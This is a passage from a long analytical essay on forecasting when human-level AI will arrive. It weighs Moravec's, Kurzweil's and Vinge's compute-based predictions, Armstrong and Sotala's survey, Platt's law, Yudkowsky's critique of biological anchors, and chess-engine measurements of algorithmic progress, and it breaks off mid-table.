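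Abilities also arrived in an unexpected order. Moravec planned for robots to repeat the evolution of vertebrates, starting with lizard-like machines, then mouse-like and monkey-like ones, and ending with human reasoning. By the early 2020s, programs were writing essays and computer code while household robots still mostly cleaned floors. Moravec's 1998 paper partly anticipated this. It compared computing to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He was right that chess and theorem proving would come before movement, but he also placed social interaction among the last abilities, and programs learned to hold a conversation long before robots could tidy a room.

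### What laboratories now pay

Moravec based his later dates on the $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would pay for an AI supercomputer. Between 1998 and the 2020s, investors became willing to pay for one.

The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. Finishing such a run in three months takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, equivalent to 130,000 of Moravec's human-equivalent machines running continuously. At his target price of $1,000 each, they would cost $130 million. The actual cost is higher because data-centre chips cost more than home computers and never run at full speed for months.

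Moravec had allowed for some exceptions. In his exchange with Hanson, he speculated that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers much more computing power, which would speed up the work somewhat. He also hoped that a mass market for household robots would attract far more money than any government programme. Private investment did reach that scale, but it went into software.

Moravec underestimated how much money laboratories would have for computers, which should have made his dates too late. A laboratory that spends a hundred thousand times as much as he assumed gets the same computing power about 17 doublings earlier, which is 17 years at his fastest rate. By his estimate, the supercomputers of about 2008 were already more than powerful enough to run a human-level mind. But when laboratories began to buy machines far beyond that level, they used them to train models. Moravec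 had also underestimated how much computation training would take, which should have made his dates too early. He had made only a rough allowance for it, imagining factory computers with a thousand times the power of the robots they trained, and the run described above used 130 times the power of such a computer.

### Kurzweil, Vinge and the young Yudkowsky

Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in 2023, but it did not. The RTX 5080 of 2025 falls short of his figure by a factor of about 350 at 32 bits. Even its advertised maximum of 1,801 trillion operations per second, which applies to 4-bit numbers, is about a tenth of his figure.

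Kurzweil had assumed very fast growth. In the same forecast, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain in 2023 and ten billion times as much in 2049, which requires 33 doublings, or one about every nine months. At a talk around 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the curve should continue unchanged for decades after machines had become as intelligent as people, since those machines would presumably speed up the design of computers. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs was what would keep the trend going.

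Moravec's date for human-level AI was 2029, not 2023, as Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes, and it has not yet passed. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, that will be poor evidence for his method, because he was wrong about the hardware from which he derived the date.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge began a 1993 talk for NASA by saying that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Later in the talk he gave a range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky thinks the range should count as the real forecast, and suspects the thirty years was a joke about other people's predictions. Taken literally, the thirty years ran out in 2023. The range has four years left, but it spans a quarter of a century, so even a success would be weak evidence of Vinge's skill.

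Yudkowsky made his own forecast in 1999, when he was nineteen. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for "seed AI transcendence", meaning an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Neither happened. He includes the forecast in his dialogue because Luke Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, urged him to. He counts himself among those who tried to forecast AI from biology and failed, but reasonably objects to anyone using one teenager's mistake as proof that nobody can do better.

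### Armstrong and Sotala's study

A few famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the striking ones. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had found in literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% probability. When someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used the date unchanged, reasoning that the list contained few of either, in about equal numbers. This coding makes the forecasts comparable but discards their uncertainty. For example, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017.

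Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They also tested the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death.

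Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, but the study treated it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

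Armstrong then regrouped the data by the forecasters' field:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts differ a good deal, and people who have chosen to work on general AI expect it soonest. This may be because they know more or because optimists choose that work. The data, which Armstrong himself called "incredibly sparse", can't separate the two explanations.

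The paper also compares recent forecasts with 15 that had already failed, and finds that both groups tend to put AI a similar number of years away. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. The failed group therefore excludes every recent forecast with a long wait, which partly explains why its waits are short.

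Armstrong and Sotala criticize the reasoning behind compute-based forecasts. They argue that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady hard work, but badly when it needs new insights. Someone who forecasts AI from Moore's law is treating it as a matter of hard work, and so has to show that no new insight is necessary. They found that forecasters often skipped this step. They did not report separately how the compute-based forecasts performed, so their counts of dates neither support nor undermine this criticism.

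### Platt's law

Yudkowsky has a simpler explanation for the dates people give. He cites a law, which he attributes to Charles Platt, that every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. If so, forecasters would arrive at thirty years with or without their calculations. Yudkowsky brought up the law because Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050.

The table provides a rough test, using the forecasts discussed so far and three early ones by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, which are taken from *Timeline of AI timelines*. Where a forecaster gave several dates, the table uses the one that best represents human-level AI or, for Vinge, his headline date.

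| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | 2000 | 50 |
| Simon | 1965 | 1985 | 20 |
| Good | 1965 | 2000 | 35 |
| Moravec | 1978 | 2000 | 22 |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2028 | 40 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2020 | 22 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

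The median wait is 30 years, but only three of the eleven waits are 30 years, and the others range from 20 to 50. These are also well-known forecasts, not a random sample. In Armstrong and Sotala's larger collection, the most common wait was 16 to 25 years. Platt's law is false as a claim about individual forecasts, but it fits reasonably well as a loose observation that people tend to place AI two to four decades away.

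Even the loose version doesn't show that the forecasters were fooling themselves. As Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents argue, a sound method could have pointed to 2050 in any year, and they might simply have written it up in 2020. Stronger evidence would be one person repeatedly predicting the same wait. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader gives the example of Elon Musk, who promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025.

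Moravec partly fits that pattern. Between 1988 and 1999 his date moved from 2028 to 2040, so he put AI 40 years away at the start and 41 at the end, with a more optimistic remark in between. Kurzweil does not fit it, because he has kept to 2029 and the time left in his forecast has shrunk from thirty years to less than three.

### The missing comparison

Yudkowsky subtitled his dialogue "The Trick That Never Works". Christiano replied that a method can be called unreliable only in comparison with another. He pointed out that people have been calculating dates from computing power since at least the 1990s, and that many of them got dates in the 2020s or 2030s. In his view, those dates look good compared with what every other approach produced.

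Yudkowsky would answer that no approach works, because people can rarely predict when an invention will arrive more than about two years ahead. He gives the examples of aircraft and nuclear weapons, which people foresaw, but which some still said were fifty years away only two years before they arrived. If he is right, these cases are evidence against expert judgement at least as much as against extrapolation. But people who have to plan for AI will still want to know which method errs least.

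No study has scored compute-based forecasts and their rivals on the same question, but there are a few partial comparisons. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases, including Kurzweil's, and concluded that models were superior to expert judgement. That favors Moravec's kind of forecast over a hunch, though five case studies can't establish how large the advantage is. Epoch AI argues that extrapolating from current performance works better for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level, and that reasoning from first principles, as Kurzweil did, works better for the rest. Its argument doesn't include a tally of past results. Another alternative is to use superforecasters, people with proven records in predicting near-term political events. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant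 gives the superforecasters' 2022 estimates little weight, partly because their forecasts of computing power turned out very wrong.

Nobody can measure the forecasts' errors until human-level AI arrives, but they can be compared with a baseline under different assumed dates. An obvious baseline is to apply Platt's law and always forecast that human-level AI is thirty years away. If it arrives in 2030, Moravec's 1988 forecast would be two years early, and the thirty-year rule, applied in 1988, would be twelve years early. But the rule would beat his forecasts of 1978, 1998 and 1999, and would tie with Kurzweil's. If it arrives in 2045, Moravec would beat the rule in 1988 and 1999 and lose to it in 1978 and 1998. On either assumption, Moravec's forecasts do not consistently beat a rule that takes no account of computing power.

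## The objection that compute does not buy a known result

The computers Moravec predicted mostly arrived on time but his robots did not, as one would expect if AI needs computing power and something else. Critics had argued since the 1970s that what people can make a computer do depends on what they know, so a forecast of computing power alone can't determine when AI will arrive.

### McCarthy's missing breakthroughs

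McCarthy thought in the 1970s that AI lacked breakthroughs rather than computing power. Moravec recalled him jokingly putting the shortage at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy still held much the same view in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers thought fundamental new ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come.

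Moravec's best evidence for the power of hardware was progress in chess, which McCarthy took as a sign of ignorance. An MIT program won a class D trophy in 1967, and ten years later a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota open tournament and earned a Master rating. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft encyclopedia article, McCarthy (1978) thought this less impressive than it looked, because the later program ran on an extremely fast computer and examined hundreds of thousands of positions before each move. By 2007 he had generalized the point, arguing that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently.

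The 1978 article has a good example of how such understanding can reduce the compute a program needs. A chess master wrote a program that considered seven plausible moves, seven replies to each, and so on for four moves, which makes 2,401 final positions. He had not noticed that most of them were irrelevant. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can ignore all the other replies to that move. Programmers developed this observation into a method called alpha-beta search. If the program tries the best moves first, it chooses the same move after evaluating only 97 positions, about 25 times fewer.

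McCarthy never showed that a 1970s computer could run a human-level mind and, unlike Moravec, gave no estimate of how much computation an efficient program would need. He also accepted that programmers could substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding", as they had in chess. If that works for intelligence in general, faster computers could make AI arrive sooner even if the Newtons and Einsteins never appear. His own example of Go shows how hard it is to separate the effects of computation and understanding. In 2007 he called the poor play of Go programs a scandalous weakness and blamed a lack of understanding. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, it used both new methods and far more computing power.

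### Hanson's question about firing researchers

Moravec blamed thirty disappointing years of AI on the 1-MIPS computers that most researchers had to use. Hanson, an economist, replied that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If progress depends instead on the fastest computer anyone in AI could use, Moravec had to show that its speed had also stood still from 1960 to 1990. Hanson thought that some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers built from thousands of small processors, before 1990.

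In 1992 Moravec spent part of a sabbatical fitting a robot's mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors exchanged data too slowly, so he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, which two of his desktop workstations could have matched. He also calculated that firing people and giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would have multiplied those sites' computing power by 100, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic the plan would still work, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers gives each of them ten times as much.

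Moravec then conceded that if someone gave 100 trillion operations per second to a few researchers overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He still believed that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998. A few days later he sent Hanson the toy model mentioned earlier, in which the price of computing halves every year. A researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, so a thousand of each cost $200 million a year. In each successive scenario, Moravec fired more people and divided the same computing budget among those who remained. The last column below, which is not in his model, multiplies the number of researchers by the years they have.

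| Researchers | Computing power each, in workstations | Year when the computers are powerful enough | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

Moravec preferred the larger group because many contributions to information technology had come from luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

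To see what the model leaves out, suppose that the necessary discoveries take 5,000 researcher-years, whatever computers people use. A thousand researchers would finish in five years and then wait another fifteen for the hardware. But 125 researchers would need forty years and ten would need five hundred, so the price of computing would hardly matter to them. If the discoveries take 50,000 researcher-years, a thousand researchers would need fifty years, and AI would arrive thirty years later than the hardware forecast implies.

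Faster computers also let each person test more ideas, as Moravec knew from his own work on vision. If the number of useful tests each person can run rises in proportion to their computing power, firing people would not reduce the total. The ten researchers could run as many tests each year as the thousand, because total computing power is the same in every row of the table. If computing power has no effect on the number of useful tests, the ten would run only a hundredth as many. Moravec's dates depend on an answer somewhere between these two, but he didn't say where.

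The published exchange ends with Hanson asking for this missing piece. He said a complete model would specify how many trials AI requires, what each costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Better still would be a production function, the economists' term for a formula relating output to inputs, which would give the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. Hanson added that if research teams could grow without becoming less efficient, the best plan would be to stop work immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. A million people would complete 5,000 researcher-years of work in two days. Research doesn't work like that, since later discoveries build on earlier ones, but nothing in Moravec's model ruled it out.

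### Fields that lacked knowledge

Hanson, who complained that Moravec had drawn his examples from fields limited by computing speed, added that many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason. They chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the vast amount of knowledge that somebody would have to encode, a task that faster computers would not obviously make easier.

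Moravec thought these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether that knowledge would accumulate as fast as the hardware improved. Moravec admitted that larger AI systems would need far more experiments and data than anyone had gathered, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply them. His forecast therefore depended on data as well as computing power, but he had no growth curve for data.

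Programs eventually got their terabytes, mostly from text that people had already written. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and faster computers made it practical to learn from so much text. Moravec was therefore right that hardware mattered even where knowledge seemed to be the limit. But the supply of suitable data was partly luck, as one reader argued in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy. Other skills may have no equally rich record to learn from. Another reader answered that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computing for one model could, for a tenth of that sum, hire 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each.

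Duch, the commentator who told Moravec that an intelligent machine also needs the right structure, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as one that had concentrated on speed. This government programme of the 1980s advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and in Duch's view not much came of it. He thought the hard problems lay elsewhere, for example in how to represent complex knowledge, time and space. Copying the brain was also difficult, because researchers could simulate a few neurons accurately or many neurons crudely, but the crude ones couldn't do the same job.

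The Japanese project shows that performing more operations of one kind doesn't necessarily produce intelligence. But it doesn't refute Moravec. He believed that AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak, so he would have expected the project to fail even if its designers had chosen the right operations.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* combines McCarthy's emphasis on knowledge with Hanson's demand for a formula. Yudkowsky's central argument has six steps:

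1. The arrival of human-level AI depends on the compute supply, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much compute they need at each level of knowledge.
2. AI becomes possible when the rising supply meets the requirement, which falls as knowledge grows.
3. Forecasters can graph the supply and extrapolate it.
4. Nobody can graph the growth of the relevant knowledge.
5. Nobody knows how much compute is necessary at any given level of knowledge, and biology doesn't tell us.
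6. Therefore nobody can calculate when the two lines will cross.

In symbols, let S(t) be the supply in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the compute requirement at that state of knowledge. The date is the solution of

S(t) = R(K(t))

The brain's computing power doesn't appear in this equation. That figure would give the date only if R happened to equal it when the lines crossed. Yudkowsky regards the brain as one data point about how much computation evolution needed with its methods, which were very different from those of engineers.

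He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it would give no date, because nobody knows the current minimum. Someone might claim that the minimum is 200 and the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190, and correctly calculate from those figures that the danger begins in fifteen years, but the 200 would be made up.

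The table below does the same for AI. It shows the wait in years for various starting requirements and rates of progress in knowledge, if supply doubles every 18 months.

| Requirement today | Halves every year | Halves every 2.5 years | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times supply | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 million times supply | 12 | 19 | 30 |
| 1 trillion times supply | 24 | 37 | 60 |

To use the table, a forecaster has to choose a row and a column. Step 4 is the claim that nobody can choose the column, and step 5 is the claim that nobody can choose the row. Step 4 is weaker, because researchers can measure how quickly better methods have reduced the compute needed for particular tasks. Step 5 is harder to answer, because measuring how fast the compute needed to recognise images is falling doesn't reveal how much is now needed for a task that no program has done. Moravec and Cotra both used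 biology to choose the row.

Yudkowsky's best historical evidence is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the results of 107 models from about half a dozen families. The team didn't use the same computing power on one large neural network, as a modern programmer might, because in 2007 wider networks didn't help much and deeper ones didn't work. Within a few years, researchers had learned to train deep networks, which kept improving as they grew. The same amount of compute then produced a much better result because of a discovery that nobody could have predicted from a chart of computer prices.

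In the comments on the dialogue, Mark Xu drew a more hopeful conclusion from this kind of history. He suggested that more compute improves every method over some range, and that new methods mainly extend that range. If researchers reliably find the next method soon after they have enough compute to use it, performance will rise fairly smoothly with compute even though each method eventually stalls. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked why one smooth relation should hold across very different methods. Xu's account fits the years since 2012 reasonably well, but no known principle guarantees that the pattern will continue as far as human-level AI.

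Carl Shulman offered a different defense of the emphasis on compute, which nearly supplies Hanson's production function. He treats AI progress as the product of computing power, human research effort and time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thinks compute probably explains more of the change and deserves most of a forecaster's attention. Another reader objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of ideas, so slow growth in research effort doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge.

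Shulman's conclusion also depends on whether compute can replace ideas. If it can, the input that grows fastest will drive most of the progress. If AI needs a minimum of each, the slowest-growing input will determine when it arrives, and even a millionfold increase in compute won't help while a necessary idea is missing. In chess, compute could mostly replace ideas, whereas large neural networks before deep learning needed ideas that more compute couldn't replace.

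### The 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky also applies Moravec's reasoning to energy, to try to show that its form is invalid. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can get 20 watts of power. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, already drew about 150 kilowatts, enough for 7,500 brains. He argues that predicting when AI will arrive by matching the brain's computation is no more sensible than predicting it by matching the brain's energy use.

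Computers use energy very differently from brains, which is the obvious objection to comparing the two by energy. Yudkowsky answers that they will use computation very differently too. People can see the difference in energy use because they know that neurons pump ions across their membranes and transistors switch currents. He thinks they accept the comparison of computation because they don't know how the brain uses its operations or how the first human-level AI will use its own, and that they would find differences just as large if they did.

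The power needed for a given calculation falls as hardware improves, just as the compute needed for a given ability falls as knowledge improves. ENIAC performed about 5,000 additions a second, so reaching Moravec's 10^14 operations per second with 1945 technology would have taken 20 billion ENIACs and 3 million gigawatts. An engineer could have calculated that figure in 1945, but could not have used it to date anything without also forecasting how quickly hardware would become more efficient. Xu, who was defending the use of compute, conceded that an estimate of how much computation AI would need with 2020 methods might go wrong in the same way.

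In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky listed what would have to be true before he took a forecast based on power consumption seriously. AI would have to have improved steadily as machines used more power for computing. Machines would have to have come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power consumption just as they began to succeed at vision and speech, and to have shown roughly an insect's abilities at about an insect's level of power. There would also have to be no better measure available. Karnofsky thinks computation is a better measure, because extra power is mainly used to perform more of it. He also thinks scientists are more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computations, which is a matter of software, than its efficiency in using energy.

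Karnofsky's reply refutes the claim that the energy and compute comparisons must be either both sound or both unsound. Two arguments can have the same form but very different evidence behind them. Computers drew more than 20 watts for decades while their abilities remained poor, and those abilities improved when the machines performed more operations per watt. That is a good reason to prefer compute as a measure of progress.

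The fact that AI improves with more compute is only weak evidence that it will reach human level at the brain's level of compute. A student's marks may rise with every hour of study, but that doesn't show how many hours they need to pass. To estimate how much compute human-level AI needs, a forecaster needs cases in which a machine with an animal's computing power has the animal's abilities. Karnofsky's condition about insects is therefore the most important one, and the evidence for it is mixed. Moravec thought that the robots of 1998 drove across country with about an insect's computing power, but the lizard-like robots he predicted had not appeared years after affordable computers reached his figure for a lizard.

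### A probability for the conversion rate

One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* accepted that nobody knows how efficiently AI will use compute compared with the brain, but argued that forecasters can treat this efficiency as another uncertain quantity and assign probabilities to its possible values. A less uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power is still useful if it helps to estimate how much AI will need.

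Write the requirement as the brain's computing power B multiplied by a conversion rate k:

C = B × k

If k is 1, engineers need as much compute as the brain uses, and if k is 1,000, they need a thousand times as much. Suppose that a forecaster's typical error (the standard deviation) is one order of magnitude for B and three for k, and that the two errors are independent. Errors of this kind combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

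√(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 orders of magnitude

If supply doubles every 18 months and the requirement stays constant, that is a typical error of about 16 years. If neuroscientists measured B exactly, the remaining error would be three orders of magnitude, or 15 years, which is only about a year less. Someone with no estimate of the brain, whose typical error for B might be five orders of magnitude, would start from a combined error of 29 years. With these assumed figures, a rough estimate like Moravec's narrows the forecast considerably, but refining it further barely helps.

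A forecaster can also allow for the possibility that existing ideas will not be enough with any amount of compute. According to a commenter on Karnofsky's essay, Cotra gave this about a 10% chance. Her overall distribution, as Scott Alexander summarises it in *Biological Anchors*, reached 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The need for a breakthrough is a reason to spread the probabilities over a wide range of dates, but McCarthy's conclusion that nobody can predict the date is too strong if it means that nobody can assign probabilities to it.

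Yudkowsky accepts that forecasters have to use probabilities, but he objects to centring them on a biological figure and treating the result as the modest choice. The widest distribution isn't always the most modest. For example, someone might reason that people have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AI, and so give a median date 50,000 years from now. That distribution is extremely wide, but it implies about a 99% chance that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which almost anyone would call overconfident. A forecaster who adds uncertainty to k therefore still has to decide where to put its middle value. Karnofsky expects scientists to use computation about as well as the brain does, which would put that value near 1, but no measurement of the brain can confirm this judgement about future engineering.

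In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky himself agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that critics have pointed out to him, but he still finds the estimates useful for setting rough limits rather than predicting a date.

Moravec's date does not follow from his estimate of the brain, because it requires a value of k that he had no way of knowing. The estimate could still be informative if a brain that used more computation would make a higher compute requirement for AI more likely. Yudkowsky writes that someone ignorant of how both brains and future AIs use computation "should not assert much internal correlation between them". But even a weak correlation would make the brain a poor guide to the date rather than a useless one, and neither Yudkowsky's three factors nor his 20-watt comparison shows that the correlation is zero.

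## How far better algorithms replace hardware

Yudkowsky says that a forecaster would need a graph of how much people know about building AI. Nobody has one, but researchers can measure one effect of that knowledge, the drop in compute needed to do the same job. If better methods cut compute by about the same factor wherever researchers measure it, knowledge acts as a multiplier on compute, and a forecaster can extrapolate that multiplier as they would the price of chips.

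### Measuring effective compute

To measure the saving, a researcher fixes a level of performance P and finds how much compute an old method and a new one each need to reach it. The gain is the ratio

gain(P) = C_old(P) / C_new(P)

If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 10^18, the new method is 100 times as efficient. A developer who uses 10^18 FLOP with the new method then has 10^20 FLOP of effective compute, which is the amount the old method would need to reach the same score.

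This describes progress well at one level of performance. But a forecaster needs to know the gain at human level, which nobody can measure because nobody has reached that level yet. A gain measured at a lower level is a reliable estimate of the gain at human level only if the ratio stays much the same as P rises. The new method's advantage may instead grow as both methods get more compute, or the old method may never reach P, in which case the ratio has no finite value.

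One can also hold compute fixed and measure how much performance rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, uses both approaches. For a fixed level of capability, it identifies models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. For a fixed budget, it groups models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference amount and tracks how their capability rose over time. The second approach works even when an old method could never match a new one. But its results are in capability points per year, and a forecaster who wants to convert those points into compute still has to know how capability rises with compute.

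### The chess experiments

Chess is a convenient test because programs have competed for decades and their strength can be measured consistently with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. In 2021 Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a careful comparison of old and new programs, and set out the design in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to separate the gains from better software, from bigger computers, and from adapting software to bigger computers.

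Christiano's design has two matches. In the first, the old program plays on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds the smallest amount of compute with which the new program can beat it. In the second, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the experimenter increases the old program's compute until it can compete. In Christiano's invented example, the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware's compute in the first match, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware's compute in the second, so the gain is 100 by one measure and 10,000 by the other. The first measure shows how much programmers have improved at the task the old program was designed for. The second also includes their adaptation to faster machines.

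A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as Hippke had already tried something like the first match, in 2020. He slowed Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, to the speed it would run at on a 1997 home computer. Its rating fell from about 3,400 to about 3,000, still above Kasparov's 2,860. IBM had needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997.

Christiano used Hippke's later graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he estimated that someone with the modern program could have won that championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on compute as the winner, and that someone with modern hardware could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware had improved much more than software. With a 50-fold software gain over twenty years, the compute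 needed halved about every three and a half years.

Christiano then asked how someone could reach the strength of 2015 programs, and got the opposite answer. Adding compute to the old programs basically can't bring them to that level, so software looks far more important.

Hippke had difficulty running the second match, as he describes in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He couldn't connect the 1990s version of Fritz to modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6, a later version of a program that had won the 1992 championship. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, which shows that it was weaker but not by how much. Their published ratings differed by 1,129 points, and with that gap Rebel should draw about one game in 2,200 and lose the rest.

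Hippke compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute (between 30 and 35) to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the number of positions that Stockfish could examine on a good processor costing under $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million a second. Giving the older version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. That closed half of the rating gap between the two versions in a list covering many programs, or 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's developers had found by playing versions against each other. Hippke attributed the remaining 50% to 70% of the progress to algorithms.

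A 32-fold gain in eight years means the compute needed halved about every 19 months, twice as fast as in the comparison with Fritz. Part of the difference may come from neural networks, which Stockfish has used to evaluate positions since version 12. Training those networks took compute, but Hippke counted only the compute used during play. Christiano avoided this problem by choosing Stockfish 8. Hippke also tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

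The answer depends on the level mainly because each program gains less and less from extra compute. According to Hippke, doubling a program's compute adds about 300 points when it has very little, about 70 in the range where programs usually run, and about 30 after roughly ten doublings. Suppose an old program is 420 points behind. If each doubling adds 70 points, it needs six doublings, or 64 times the compute, to catch up. If each adds 30, it needs fourteen, or about 16,000 times the compute. If its rating has stopped rising, no amount of extra compute is enough. Each doubling therefore adds more points to an old program at the level of its own time than near the level of a much later program.

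Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, put this into a rough formula. Leaving out all constants, he supposed that a program's rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of its compute C, while software adds a steady amount each year t:

Elo = log(log C) + t

If compute grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, then log C = t and

Elo = log t + t

rate of improvement = 1/t + 1

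The first term is hardware's contribution and the second is software's. Hardware contributes more at first and software more later, although the pace of each stays the same. Steiner only judged the shape of the curve by eye, but his formula illustrates why a historian of chess could find that hardware mattered most in one period and software in the next.

Chess may also be a misleading example. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that chess programmers made slow, steady progress by collecting small tricks, and that people study chess partly because its record is long and regular. In some other fields, the reader wrote, a single paper has cut the compute needed by twenty orders of magnitude, while in others the methods have barely changed and nearly all the improvement came from hardware. A forecaster who applies the rate from chess to AI as a whole assumes that AI resembles the steady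 cases.

### Measured rates of algorithmic progress

Katja Grace made an early attempt to compare several fields in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra didn't use the results directly, but she noted that Christiano thought they were consistent with the compute needed for a fixed task halving every 13 to 36 months. Scott Alexander quotes her notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

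Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made a more controlled measurement in 2020. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition models published up to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, and counted the FLOP this took. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had, and the six results fitted a trend in which the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Their paper also describes similar progress in mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation used for scheduling and logistics. On fixed hardware, the time the best commercial programs took to solve a standard set of problems halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

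These rates measure progress on standards that researchers had already reached, and AlexNet's accuracy was easy to match by 2019. Alexander reports that later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's figure and chose an even slower rate, which was the mistake that hurt her forecast most.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher for language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would require about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year from a 2024 study, presumably the same one.

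The table puts all these results on one scale. The yearly gains are calculated from the halving times, or the other way round.

| What was compared | Time to halve the compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chess at 1995 championship level, over 20 years | 43 months | 1.2 times |
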